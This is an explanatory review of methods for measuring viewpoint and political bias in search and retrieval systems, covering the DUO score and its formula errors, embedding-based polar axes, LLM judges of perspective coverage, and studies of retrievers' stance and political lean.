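4. The researchers average the embeddings of the distractors that imitate each side and subtract one average from the other.

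The resulting direction, b, should contain only differences of style. They remove it from every embedding and run PCA again:

repaired x = x − (x · b) b

Here b has length 1. In the simplified example, the distractors would be at (0, 2) and (0, −2), so b is the legal-language direction. After the repair, the industry's articles are at (1, 0), the users' articles are at (−1, 0), and the encyclopedia entry is at (0, 0), where it should be.

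The repair works only if the distractors are neutral. Suppose they keep half the opinion of the articles they imitate and lie at (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2). The repair then removes some of the opinion along with the style. The neutral entry gets the same score as the articles by BitTorrent users, so an error towards one side is replaced by an equally misleading error towards the other. Step 3 is meant to prevent this, but it depends on GPT-3.5 recognising every sentence that bears on the question.

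Ziems and colleagues checked whether the repair changed their comparison of search systems. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.89 on the generated articles and 0.94 on the web pages. This suggests that style doesn't drive the comparison, but it doesn't show that individual documents are now better placed, since the paper gives no accuracy figures for the repaired axis. Removing differences in vocabulary can also remove evidence of opinion, because the choice between "unborn baby" and "fetus" is a difference in style that often reveals the writer's view.

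### Who decides what the two sides are?

Wikipedia's English-speaking editors influence which questions the collection contains. About 72% of the collection's country-specific political topics involve countries where English is an official, majority or secondary language, and the United States appears in 62% of the Western issues. An average over the whole collection therefore mostly reflects what these editors argue about, although this doesn't distort the axis for any single question.

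GPT-3.5's choice of sides affects every axis. "Revolutionary thinker" and "biased ideologist" are not opposites, since someone could believe that Marx was both. A reader who considers him fair-minded but unoriginal has no obvious place on the axis. The BitTorrent question already assumes that the law should be enforced, and its two sides are interest groups rather than answers to the question. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data, the instructions and the choice of topics can all bias the result.

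The model's writing also determines where zero is, because zero is the midpoint of the eight articles, not an independent standard of neutrality. If GPT-3.5 argued stridently for capitalism and cautiously for socialism, the midpoint would lie on the capitalist side, and a neutral page would score slightly towards socialism.

Many questions have more than two sides. On drug policy, one person may want prison sentences for users, another may want legal sale, and a third may want treatment for users while drugs stay illegal. A single axis between punishment and legal sale would probably place the third view near the middle, where it would look like a compromise or a neutral summary. Three distinct positions generally need two axes, just as three points usually don't fall on one line.

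Ziems and colleagues propose, but do not test, an extension for such cases. The model would write articles for several pairs of viewpoints, and PCA would return several directions instead of one. Each document would then have a polarization score for every direction, and each ranking would have a bias score for every direction. An auditor could report all the bias scores or only the worst. The extension would need new articles, because the second direction in a set written for only two sides reflects leftover differences such as style or emphasis. Even with suitable articles, one direction might combine two disagreements, because PCA picks directions by how much the articles vary along them.

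### Axes from social networks and newspapers

Other researchers have looked for political axes in text that people wrote, using information about who wrote or published it in place of labels. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) uses Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums. People tend to visit forums where others share their politics, so if two forums have many users in common, people in both should discuss a subject such as abortion in similar ways.

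For each year from 2013 to 2019, the researchers took about 1,000 political terms and represented how each forum used them by averaging embeddings from the language model BERT. They then trained a program to predict from these embeddings which forums shared users. The program could rotate the embedding space and was penalized for every dimension it used, so it learned to discard dimensions that didn't help. It kept between 6 and 19 of BERT's 768 dimensions and predicted almost as well as with all of them. In the remaining dimensions, the forums "socialism" and "conservatives" formed separate clusters in the earlier years. PCA on the full embeddings didn't separate them, which again suggests that ordinary text differs more in other ways than in politics.

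The axis changed over time. A simple classifier using the reduced embeddings could tell the socialist forum from the conservative one with 95% accuracy in 2013, but only 62% in 2019. With the full embeddings, accuracy fell only from 89% to 84%, so the text still reflected the difference between left and right. But after 2016, the reduced embeddings separated supporters of Donald Trump from opponents, which had apparently become the more important division on Reddit. An axis built from articles by GPT-3.5 won't reflect such a change unless someone generates new articles.

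Hofmann and colleagues' method needs a network in which connected groups tend to agree, but they note that forums can also share users because they are in conflict. Search results usually come without such a network, but most news articles have a known publisher. In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) used publishers to map about 100 news outlets by their choice of phrases. They collected about three million articles from 2019 and 2020, including about 779,000 on the topics they analysed, and counted how often each outlet used each phrase. In articles about Black Lives Matter, the conservative site PJ Media used "riots" 0.97 times per article and the *New York Times* 0.02 times.

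They then applied a method similar to PCA, but adapted to counts, to each topic. The first component mostly reflects how common a phrase is and how much an outlet publishes, so they set it aside and examined the next two. For Black Lives Matter, one of these separated left-wing from right-wing outlets in close agreement with existing ratings, which the method had not used. Outlets' positions on that axis had a correlation of 0.90 with their positions on the corresponding axis for abortion. On military spending, the main division was over the establishment. Outlets critical of it, from both left and right, used phrases such as "military industrial complex", while CNN appeared next to the conservative *National Review* and Fox News. So even in American political news, the main axis is not always left against right.

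Counting phrases fails when opponents use the same word. Most American outlets that write about "socialism" do so disapprovingly, so the method treats frequent use of the word as a sign that an outlet is on the right. It therefore places *Jacobin* and *Socialist Alternative*, both openly socialist, on the right. This would be a serious error for the question of whether capitalism or socialism serves people better. The method also needs manual work. For each topic, a program picked the 1,000 most informative phrases, and people then removed those that were irrelevant, repetitive or too vague.

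*PRISM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small amount of human judgement to get a clearer axis. It starts from published ratings of news outlets as left, centre or right and gives each article the rating of its outlet. A program groups the articles by subject and keeps the groups whose ratings vary most. A language model then writes a short description of the left-wing and right-wing positions in each group, and a second model, trained on the outlet ratings, scores how well an article fits each description. The difference between the two scores is the article's position on that subject, so each subject has its own axis with named ends.

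On one news collection, a classifier using these positions predicted outlets' ratings with 86% accuracy, compared with 48% to 50% for three general embedding models. On a second collection the advantage was much smaller, 74% against 64% to 69%. Both tests judged each article by its outlet's rating rather than the opinion it expressed, so a program could score well by recognising house style and still misplace a left-wing column in a right-wing newspaper.

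## How does the DUO score work, and what did it show about eight search systems?

DUO, which Ziems and colleagues define as the "Discounted Uniformity of Opinions", turns the polarization scores of a ranked list into one number between 0 and 1. It uses the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, to measure how spread out the scores of the first few documents are. These scores are further apart on a balanced page, where a reader meets both sides early, than on a one-sided page.

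### From six documents to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the variance of the polarization scores in the top 2, the top 3 and so on down to the whole list.
2. Divide each variance by log2 i, where i is the number of documents counted, so that variety near the top matters more.
3. Add up the results to get a sum, S.
4. Compare S with the highest and lowest sums that any order of the same documents could produce:

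DUO = (highest S − actual S) / (highest S − lowest S)

The most varied order gets 0 and the least varied gets 1. In the capitalism example, each essay for capitalism (C) scores +1 and each essay for socialism (S) scores −1. The table shows the variances for three possible orders.

| Documents counted | Discount | C C C S S S | C C S C S S | C S C S C S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
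| Top 3 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Top 5 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| All 6 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted sum | | 1.175 | 1.736 | 2.861 |
| DUO | | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

For example, the top four documents in the first order score +1, +1, +1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, the squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, and the average of those is 0.75.

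There are only twenty possible orders, so scoring them all is easy. The examples below start with C, but swapping the two sides gives the same scores.

| Example | How many of the 20 orders score this | DUO |
|---|---|---|
| C C C S S S | 2 | 1 |
| C C S C S S | 2 | 0.67 |
| C C S S C S | 4 | 0.59 |
| C S C C S S | 4 | 0.07 |
| C S C S C S | 8 | 0 |

DUO depends mostly on the first two documents. It is at least 0.59 if they take the same side and at most 0.07 if they take opposite sides. The average over all twenty orders is 0.30, which is the expected score of a random shuffle.

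When one side has more documents, DUO gives a higher bias score to rankings that put the minority view last than to rankings that put it first. With four essays for capitalism (C) and two for socialism (S), the ranking C C C C S S scores 1 and S S C C C C scores 0.45. The older measure rND does the opposite, so DUO is better suited to an auditor who wants to know whether a search engine hides unpopular opinions.

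The fourth step takes far more computation for longer lists, because ten documents with different scores have about 3.6 million possible orders. Ziems and colleagues call this computation an obstacle to using DUO for reordering results, and their code includes an approximation that uses random sampling. Sampling can miss the true best and worst orders, which would exaggerate the differences between lists.

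### An error in the published formula

The formula in the paper does not produce these results, because it measures each score's distance from the mean of the whole list rather than the mean of the documents counted so far. In the six-essay example, the mean of the whole list is zero and every essay is 1 away from it. Every variance is 1, so every order has the same sum and DUO becomes zero divided by zero.

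When the scores differ in strength, the printed formula gives an answer, but it can be wrong. For example, if two forceful essays for capitalism score +2 and four milder essays for socialism score −1, the mean is again zero. The printed formula gives the ranking C C S S S S a perfect 0, because the forceful essays are furthest from the mean and come first. If the formula instead uses the mean of the documents counted so far, the same ranking scores 0.45.

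The paper's illustration shows that the researchers intended the mean to come from the same articles as the variance. Its caption gives the first three pro-capitalism articles a variance of zero, which is true only if the mean comes from those three, whereas the printed formula would give 1.

A smaller problem is that the printed sum starts at rank 1, where the discount divides by zero, as it would in the original rND. Starting at rank 2 avoids this and loses nothing, because a single document has no variance. Dividing by log2(i + 1) instead, as the adapted rND does, changes the score of C C S C S S from 0.67 to 0.62 and the random average from 0.30 to 0.29.

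Both errors appear in the preprint and in the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics. The data release, SALT-NLP's *PAIR* (2024), contains the two document collections and their relevance labels but no scoring program. The audit's figures probably come from the intended formula, since they agree fairly well with measures that use labels, but the published text alone isn't enough to confirm this. The calculations below use the intended formula, with the sum starting at rank 2.

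### What would a shuffled list score?

Shuffled lists average a DUO of 0.30 only when every document on a side has exactly the same score. Real scores vary, so the best possible order starts with the most extreme document from each side, and few shuffled lists come close to that order. A DUO of 0.6 may therefore be less bad than a comparison with 0.30 suggests.

Suppose eight articles score ±0.7, ±0.9, ±1.1 and ±1.3, with one article on each side at each strength. If all eight scored exactly +1 or −1, shuffled lists would average 0.28. With these modest differences in strength, they average 0.52, even though the two sides are equally far apart on average and the shuffling is equally random.

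The baseline is higher still for web pages, because their scores have a single peak around zero. For example, ten pages scoring ±0.1, ±0.4, ±0.7, ±1.0 and ±1.5 have roughly that distribution, and shuffled lists of them average 0.67.

The audit found DUO scores between 0.57 and 0.62 on generated articles and between 0.63 and 0.67 on web pages. Ziems and colleagues don't report what shuffled lists of the same documents would have scored, so the systems could be more one-sided than chance, less one-sided, or no different, depending on how the actual scores are spread. The baseline is probably higher for web pages, so the higher scores there don't show that search systems treat real pages less fairly.

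An auditor can calculate the missing baseline from scores already in hand. If a list has n documents, the variance of the top i in a random order is, on average,

variance of the whole list × n(i − 1) / ((n − 1)i)

Putting these averages into the formula for DUO gives the exact random baseline for that list. The audit could have reported this baseline next to every score.

### A neutral page can get the worst score

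Variance increases when opinions are stronger as well as when the sides are more mixed. DUO therefore gives higher scores to lists that put extreme documents first, which matters most for web pages. The table shows the scores for four ways of ordering the ten pages above.

| Order of the ten pages | DUO |
|---|---|
| Alternating sides, most extreme first | 0 |
| Random shuffle, on average | 0.67 |
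| All five pages for capitalism first, most extreme first | 0.83 |
| Alternating sides, most neutral first | 1 |

The last list opens with two nearly neutral pages, continues with mild arguments from each side and ends with the extreme pages. It gets the worst possible score because its first few polarization scores are all close to zero, although many readers would consider it the fairest of the four. A list that opens with five pages for capitalism scores better because those pages range from fierce to mild.

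The same thing happens to a lesser degree with the generated articles. If the eight articles alternate between sides but start with the mildest pair, the list scores 0.69. If the list instead opens with the two strongest articles for capitalism, then the two strongest for socialism, and alternates after that, it scores 0.44.

Ziems and colleagues discuss other research that tries to put neutral documents first and leave out the most polarized ones. They call this goal complementary to theirs and especially important on sensitive subjects. But the two goals can conflict. A search engine that opened with a neutral encyclopedia entry and a careful news summary could get a high DUO, and a developer who reordered the results to lower the score might replace them with two opposing polemics.

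DUO also doesn't depend on where the zero point of the polar axis lies. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same amount, leaves DUO unchanged, so a midpoint too far towards one side has no effect. But this also means DUO can't show that a page presents only one side. Suppose all six essays argue for capitalism, three scoring +1.1 and three +0.9. Alternating the two strengths gives a DUO of 0, the same as alternating essays for capitalism and socialism.

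The DUO score compares a list only with other orders of the same documents, so that an unbalanced corpus doesn't count against the search system. However, the system also chooses which documents make the list. If it leaves out every essay for socialism, the score doesn't reflect the omission.

### Giving the score a direction

Because basic DUO ignores which side a list favours, an average of DUO scores can't show a lean toward one side. An appendix describes a signed version, which the researchers needed for an experiment on whether search results change people's opinions. This version keeps the size of the DUO score and adds a plus or minus sign to show the favoured side. To find the sign, the program checks which side has the majority in the top 2, the top 3 and so on. It multiplies each variance by +1 or −1 accordingly, computes DUO from these signed variances and keeps only the sign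 of the result.

The printed version can't work. Its formula for the majority adds 1 where it should subtract 1, so it returns 3 or 1 instead of +1 or −1. Its last step also takes the sign of a score already rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative.

The obvious fix is to take the sign from the sum before rescaling. This works for the clearest cases, scoring C C C S S S as +1 and S S S C C C as −1. But C C S S S C and its mirror image, S S C C C S, get the same sign when they should have opposite ones. The variance is zero when the first two documents agree, so the part of the list that makes it one-sided adds nothing to the sign. The largest variances come from evenly split groups, and the program has to assign each of these ties to one side or the other. A discounted average of the polarization scores would be a simpler guide to direction.

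Even a correct sign wouldn't reveal a political lean by itself, because the ends of each polar axis are arbitrary and someone would still have to match them to left and right. Many of the questions, such as those about Beyoncé or Noam Chomsky's linguistics, have no left or right side to match. The audit reports only unsigned averages, so it contains no evidence that any of the eight systems favours the left or the right.

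### The eight systems

Ziems and colleagues tested seven open systems and Google. The open systems were all at least three years old when the paper appeared in 2024, and BM25 was much older. SPARTA and SPLADE are sparse retrievers that use a language model to set the weight of each word. ANCE, SBERT and USE-QA are dense retrievers. ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each word of a text and matches the query's words against them.

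Another model, sentence-t5-xl, placed the documents on the polar axis. Testing one system took about four hours on a machine with six consumer graphics cards. In the table, relevance is a standard score for the top ten results, where 1 is perfect. The last column covers only web pages about politics and economics.

| System | Relevance, generated articles | DUO, generated articles | Relevance, web pages | DUO, web pages | DUO, politics |
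|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SPARTA | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SPLADE | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ANCE | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SBERT | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| USE-QA | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ColBERT | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Google | – | – | – | 0.63 | 0.60 |

SPLADE's DUO on web pages is 0.62 in the paper's text but 0.67 in its table. The table must be right, because the text also ranks SPLADE as the most biased system on web pages and Google, at 0.63, as the least.

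The differences between systems are small, with a gap between best and worst of 0.05 on generated articles and 0.04 on web pages, where Google is included. The paper gives no margins of error. If a system's score on a single question typically differs from its average by about 0.2, which is plausible for a measure like this, its average over the 452 web-page questions would be uncertain by about 0.01. Most neighbouring systems in the table are no further apart than that. The averages for generated articles are more precise because they cover 3,996 questions, so the 0.05 gap there is probably not due to the particular questions the researchers drew.

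DUO scores and rankings may depend on the embedding model used to compute them. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the audit with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a weaker embedding model, in place of sentence-t5-xl. USE-QA's score on the generated articles rises from 0.57 to 0.68, and it drops from first place to a tie for third. That rise is more than twice the gap between the best and worst systems in the main audit, even though the retriever returned the same articles in the same order and only their positions on the polar axis changed.

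Ziems and colleagues describe the order of the systems as roughly stable, citing a rank correlation of 0.72 between the two versions on the generated articles. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.) They don't report the correlation for web pages, but calculating it from their table gives only 0.33. SBERT ties for second among the open systems with the stronger model but comes last with the weaker one. Since the paper recommends web pages as the more realistic test, this instability is a more serious problem than the reported correlation suggests.

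### Does balance cost relevance?

The paper points out that the most relevant systems are not always the least biased. USE-QA has the lowest DUO among the open systems on both collections, but its results are the least relevant on the generated articles and nearly the least relevant on the web pages. SPLADE's results are among the most relevant on both collections, yet it has one of the two highest DUO scores on the web pages.

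This doesn't amount to a general trade-off. The rank correlation between relevance and DUO is about 0.4 on each collection, which could easily occur by chance with seven systems. BM25, SPLADE and SBERT have the same relevance on web pages, yet their DUO scores of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.65 span most of the open systems' range.

Irrelevant results could also affect DUO directly. Each question in the generated collection has only eight relevant articles, so a list of ten has to include at least two written for other questions. USE-QA returns more of these than the other systems. An article about another subject still gets a position on the polar axis, usually for reasons unrelated to the opinion it expresses. It then changes both the actual variance and the best and worst orders used for comparison. The paper doesn't report how many results it scored per question or whether it removed irrelevant ones.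 USE-QA's low DUO may therefore reflect poor retrieval rather than better balance.

### Google ranked its own results

Google's score isn't directly comparable with the others because the web-page collection consists of Google's own top results. Google had chosen its ten pages from the whole web, and the audit measured only how it ordered them. The open systems had to choose from the pages for all 452 questions.

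The relevance scores on web pages have the same limitation. SALT-NLP released about as many relevance labels as there are pages, which suggests that a page counts as relevant only to the question for which Google returned it. Some of the 452 questions share a topic, so an open system could lose marks for finding a useful page about gun control that Google had returned for a different question on the topic. The open system would also return a different set of pages from Google's, so DUO would score the two lists against different best and worst orders.

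A fairer test would give every system the same ten pages to rank. Google's lead over the best open system is only 0.01, so that could easily change which one comes first. Testing whether Google leaves viewpoints out would require pages from outside its top ten.

### Politics and other subjects

The paper also reports scores for twelve subject areas. On web pages, USE-QA, which the paper calls the best open system, has a higher DUO than Google by 0.12 in psychiatry, 0.06 in politics and 0.05 in law. The researchers suggest that developers could use such gaps to find the subjects where a system most needs improvement.

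Other open systems do better than USE-QA in all three areas. In psychiatry, SPARTA scores 0.52, lower than Google's 0.56. In law, BM25 scores 0.62 and Google 0.63. In politics, Google has the lowest score, at 0.60, but ColBERT scores 0.62. Google has the lowest DUO in only four of the twelve areas.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few questions. Only 41 of the 3,996 questions in the full collection are about law, so the web-page sample contains about five of them if it has the same proportions. Assuming again a typical deviation of 0.2, an average over five questions would be uncertain by about 0.09, which is more than the gap of 0.05 between USE-QA and Google. The sample has perhaps 80 questions about politics, so the average for that topic would be uncertain by only about 0.02. The politics gap of 0.09 between ANCE (0.71) and ColBERT (0.62) is therefore less likely to be due to chance,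 although it also depends on the embedding model and the mixture of strong and mild pages.

### Does DUO agree with measures that use labels?

The side each generated article takes is known, so Ziems and colleagues could also score the systems with the label-based measures rND and rKL. DUO's ranking of the seven systems had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the rND ranking and 0.83 with the rKL ranking. They present this as the most important result of the audit because it suggests that DUO can replace human labels.

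Seven systems are too few to establish how close the agreement is. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so both figures only just pass. For a correlation of 0.80, the plausible range is roughly 0.1 to 0.97. The systems are also hard to tell apart on the other measures, with rND scores ranging only from 0.65 to 0.68 and four of the seven tied at 0.66.

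The researchers also report a correlation of 0.64 between the systems' DUO scores on generated articles and on web pages. They conclude that generated articles can serve as a quick substitute for real pages, but advise against relying on them alone. With only seven systems, the correlation isn't statistically significant.

The same data allowed a much stronger test. DUO and rND both score every list, so the researchers could have compared them on each of the 3,996 questions instead of averaging first. This would show whether DUO identifies the lists that are one-sided according to the labels. Averages can't show this, because two measures can rank seven systems in the same order and still disagree about most individual lists.

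The test also covers only the generated articles, which take a clear side, so differences in strength matter less. The paper has no labels to compare with DUO on web pages, where a neutral opening can get the worst score. Labelling all 4,662 pages would cost only about $2,100 at the 45 cents per document that Gezici and colleagues paid their crowd workers.

No later study appears to have repeated the DUO audit on current embedding models, so its results apply only to these older systems. A new audit could also include the shuffled baseline and report which side each list favours. The polar axis could help show which side is favoured even if DUO can't, because an average of polarization scores keeps the direction that DUO discards.

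## Do retrievers favour one side when the question is neutral?

The DUO audit can't answer this question because basic DUO doesn't measure which side a ranking favours. Detecting a preference requires knowing what each document argues. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, determined this without gold documents by listing the possible answers to each question and having a language model check whether each retrieved document supported any of them.

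### A language model as judge

The BERDS benchmark contains 3,208 questions. Roughly a third come from Arguana (a collection of arguments and counterarguments), a third from the debate website Kialo and a third from American opinion surveys. Each question has a list of statements, one per perspective. For the question of whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, the two statements are that it will do more harm than good and that it will do more good than harm. A few questions, such as which site is the best alternative to Twitter, have more than two statements. GPT-4 wrote any questions and statements missing from the sources, at a total cost of about $100. The researchers checked 60 examples and found minor errors in two.

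The judge is Mistral-7B, a small open language model that the researchers trained on about 3,000 of GPT-4's answers. It takes a 100-word passage and one statement, and outputs yes if the passage supports the statement. To test it, the researchers labelled 542 pairs of passages and statements themselves. Two people labelled 176 of these pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.56.

The judge's F1 score was 62 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real matches that the judge finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. When the researchers scored one person's labels against another's, the F1 was 66, so the judge did almost as well as a second human. Its accuracy was 88%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Only 17% of the pairs were real matches, so a judge that always answered no would score 83%. The published percentages imply the following counts:

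| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no |
|---|---|---|
| People say the passage supports the statement | 55 | 36 |
| People say it does not | 31 | 420 |

The judge missed 40% of the real matches, and more than a third of the matches it reported were wrong, so its results for a single list are unreliable. If only one passage in a top five supports socialism, the judge will miss it 40% of the time. If none does, it will still report at least one about 30% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Averages over hundreds of questions are more reliable, provided the judge detects both sides equally well.

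This method needs less preparation than a polar axis but more computation. It needs only one sentence per perspective, whereas the axis needs several generated articles per question. Once those articles exist, placing a document on the axis takes one short calculation, while the judge has to process every passage once for each perspective. Judging one of the three question sets took about three hours on a single graphics card, or 15 minutes with faster software.

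The judge works with any number of perspectives and can identify a passage that supports both sides, which a position on an axis doesn't show. It can't distinguish a neutral passage from an irrelevant one, since both get a no for every statement. It also doesn't measure how strongly a passage supports a perspective.

The error rates of the two methods aren't comparable. The best embedding model placed 95% of generated articles on the correct side of the axis, but those articles all openly argued for one of two positions. The judge assessed real web text, most of which supported neither statement. Both methods also depend on having the right list of sides. If GPT-4 leaves out a third position, neither method will show that the search results lack it.

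### How often do both sides reach the top five?

Chen and Choi measured coverage, the share of questions for which the top five passages include support for every listed perspective. On a question about capitalism and socialism, for example, a list of five passages for capitalism fails, but a list of four for capitalism and one for socialism passes in any order. Unlike DUO, coverage shows whether a side is missing from the list, but it doesn't measure the order or proportion of the sides.

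They searched three collections: Wikipedia, a snapshot of the web with 906 million passages, and the text of Google's top 100 pages for each question. DPR, Contriever and NV-Embed-v2 are dense retrievers. NV-Embed-v2, the newest and largest, led a widely used ranking of embedding models in October 2024. TART is a reranker, which reads the query together with each document and reorders another retriever's results. Here it reordered Contriever's top 100.

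| System | Coverage, Wikipedia | Coverage, web snapshot | Coverage, Google's pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8% | 25% | 22% |
| DPR | 6% | 4% | – |
| Contriever | 14% | 31% | 26% |
| TART | 15% | 36% | 28% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 18% | 40% | 35% |

Even the best system missed at least one perspective on about 60% of questions. The paper's text still names TART as the best, but its table and abstract include the higher figure for NV-Embed-v2. Using the top ten passages instead of the top five raised the best coverage to 55%.

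A list can fail because it is one-sided or because too few of its passages take any side. These causes can be separated on the Arguana questions because each question has exactly two perspectives. The table below uses the web snapshot, and its third column shows the expected coverage if each passage that took a side were equally likely to take either one.

| System | Passages that take a side | Expected coverage | Actual coverage |
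|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Contriever | 58% | 65% | 38% |
| TART | 65% | 73% | 44% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 70% | 77% | 44% |

Actual coverage is between 56% and 60% of expected coverage for all four systems. The newer ones cover more perspectives mainly because they find more passages that take a side, not because they mix the sides better. The expected figures are somewhat too high, since a retriever may find five useful passages for one question and none for another. But even if NV-Embed-v2 always found either five or none, random mixing would give 65% coverage, compared with the actual 44%, so passages retrieved for the same question evidently tend to share a side.

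The missing perspectives are usually in the collection. When the researchers pooled the top 100 passages from every system except NV-Embed-v2, they covered all perspectives for 89% of questions on the web snapshot, 81% on Google's pages and 63% on Wikipedia. Contriever's top 100 alone covered all perspectives for 83% of questions on the web snapshot, and for those questions a reader would have had to read about 18 passages on average to find them all.

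The pooled figures are probably too high, because one mistaken yes is enough to count a perspective as present. A pool can hold about 300 passages. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly answering yes on each one, independently, it would report an absent perspective 95% of the time. The errors can't be that frequent and independent everywhere, or Wikipedia would have scored far more than 63%. Still, the gap between 40% and 89% probably reflects some of these errors as well as how much better a retriever could do.

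### The side that answers yes

When one side of a two-sided question is missing from the top five results, it is usually the opposing side. Chen and Choi found this for every system they tested, including the reranker. "Opposing" here means answering no to the question as asked, so this isn't a political preference.

The judge's errors could explain part of this pattern. Many of the opposing statements are bare negations, such as the statement that more choice does not lead to unhappiness and stress. An article in praise of choice might never mention stress, so the judge could fail to count it as opposition. If the judge recognised 70% of supporting passages and 50% of opposing ones, a list with one of each would appear to contain only support 35% of the time and only opposition 15% of the time. The published error rates don't separate supporting statements from opposing ones. The web may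 also contain more passages that assert a claim than deny it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Beyond Relevance*. They used a collection of short claims, averaging 11 words, whose stance people had already labelled, and they balanced the two sides. Among the relevant claims each retriever found, they counted how many supported the query.

| Retriever | Supporting | Opposing |
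|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| DPR | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| SimCSE, supervised | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Contriever | 66.1% | 33.9% |

SimCSE is a model for comparing sentences. The paper also lists TART, but TART's two shares add up to 107.5%, so at least one is wrong.

The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many claims each percentage is based on, but in a related test with 1,431 queries, BM25, DPR and SimCSE each found the right claim for 35% to 52% of them, which suggests several hundred hits per retriever. With 500 hits, a split as uneven as BM25's would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

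A more serious problem is that each query is itself a claim, although Zhao and colleagues describe the queries as neutral because they don't ask for support or opposition. One query is the claim that schools should allow military recruitment. The claims to retrieve include one in favour, that young people should hear about the opportunities, and one against, that schoolchildren are too young to be targets. A retriever that looks for text similar to the query may favour the supporting claim, so the result may not apply to a question that names both sides equally.

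### Do the results lean left or right?

Zhao and colleagues also tested political lean, using 645 news articles that people had labelled as left, right or centre, with equal numbers of each. These queries were neutral, because they asked only for a news article on a topic such as terrorism. All six retrievers found right-wing articles more often than left-wing ones, and the researchers concluded that retrievers are biased towards right-wing news.

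The paper gives only percentages, but they are precise enough to work out the smallest counts that could produce them. The table shows these counts and the lean on the usual scale from -1 (all left) to +1 (all right). The last column gives the probability of a left-right gap at least this large if both sides were equally likely.

| Retriever | Left | Right | Centre | Smallest matching counts | Lean | Probability by chance |
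|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 27.9% | 44.3% | 27.9% | 17, 27, 17 | +0.16 | 0.17 |
| DPR | 29.4% | 37.6% | 32.9% | 25, 32, 28 | +0.08 | 0.43 |
| SimCSE, supervised | 32.0% | 41.2% | 26.8% | 31, 40, 26 | +0.09 | 0.34 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 26.1% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 29, 44, 38 | +0.14 | 0.10 |
| Contriever | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 2, 3, 2 | +0.14 | 1.00 |
| TART | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 1, 2, 0 | +0.33 | 1.00 |

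With these counts, none of the differences is statistically significant. TART's figure of 66.7% looks dramatic but could mean two articles out of three.

The true counts may be multiples of the smallest ones. BM25 found the correct article for 17.6% of the 645 queries that named an ideology, or about 114, so it could easily have found 122 articles with the plain queries instead of 61. Of those 122, 54 would have been from the right and 34 from the left, and the probability of such a gap by chance falls to about 0.04. That would be weak evidence, especially as the best result of six attempts.

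All six retrievers lean the same way, but this is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be, because the retrievers searched the same articles with the same queries. If the right-wing articles happened to mention their topics more often, all six could shift in the same direction. Reliably detecting a gap as large as BM25's would take about 150 left-wing and right-wing hits, but the published percentages for BM25 are consistent with either 44 or 88 hits.

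Kim and colleagues measured a much larger lean in the opposite direction, with a score of -0.43 for GTE-base, a small dense retriever. They used 200 test questions, such as how gun control affects public safety, so this score means that liberal top documents outnumbered conservative ones by 86. Chance can't plausibly account for that difference, but the score includes the lean of the collection, which consisted of political texts from social media, news articles and congressional newsletters.

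The two findings can both be true, because a retriever can favour right-wing documents and still return mostly left-wing ones if the collection contains enough of them. For example, if a retriever were 1.3 times as likely to pick a given right-wing document as a comparable left-wing one, its results on a balanced collection would lean right by 0.13, about what Zhao and colleagues found. If the collection had three left-wing documents for every right-wing one, its results would lean left by 0.40, close to the figure for GTE-base. This example is hypothetical, and GTE-base may still favour liberal documents itself.

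Other differences between the studies could also reverse a lean. Zhao and colleagues used labels that people had assigned to news articles, whereas Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify each text. A conservative magazine's article that reports a strike without taking a side could be labelled "right" in the first study but count as zero in the second if GPT-4o-mini classified it as having no lean. The first study also counted only articles that matched the topic, while the second used whichever document ranked first, and the studies had no retrievers in common.

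### Does the wording of a claim attract support?

The simplest explanation for why retrievers prefer supporting documents is that these documents are more similar to the query. A yes-no question contains most of the words of the claim it asks about, and people who make that claim tend to repeat them. Opponents may use other words. For example, someone against privatising social security might write about protecting pensions and never use the word "privatise".

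In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues tested retrievers on 382,545 arguments from debate sites, each with a title that states a conclusion. As an example, they list the top result from each of six retrievers for the question of whether to privatise social security. Five of the titles state that social security should be privatised, and the sixth is "Privatizing social security".

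A result whose title matches a claim may not support it. The text of BM25's top result criticises the record of privatisation. In two other results, a debater only thanks an opponent, and another contains only the word "Pass". Thakur and colleagues didn't count how many results took each side, so their example shows that retrievers match a claim's wording, but it doesn't show that this favours the claim's supporters.

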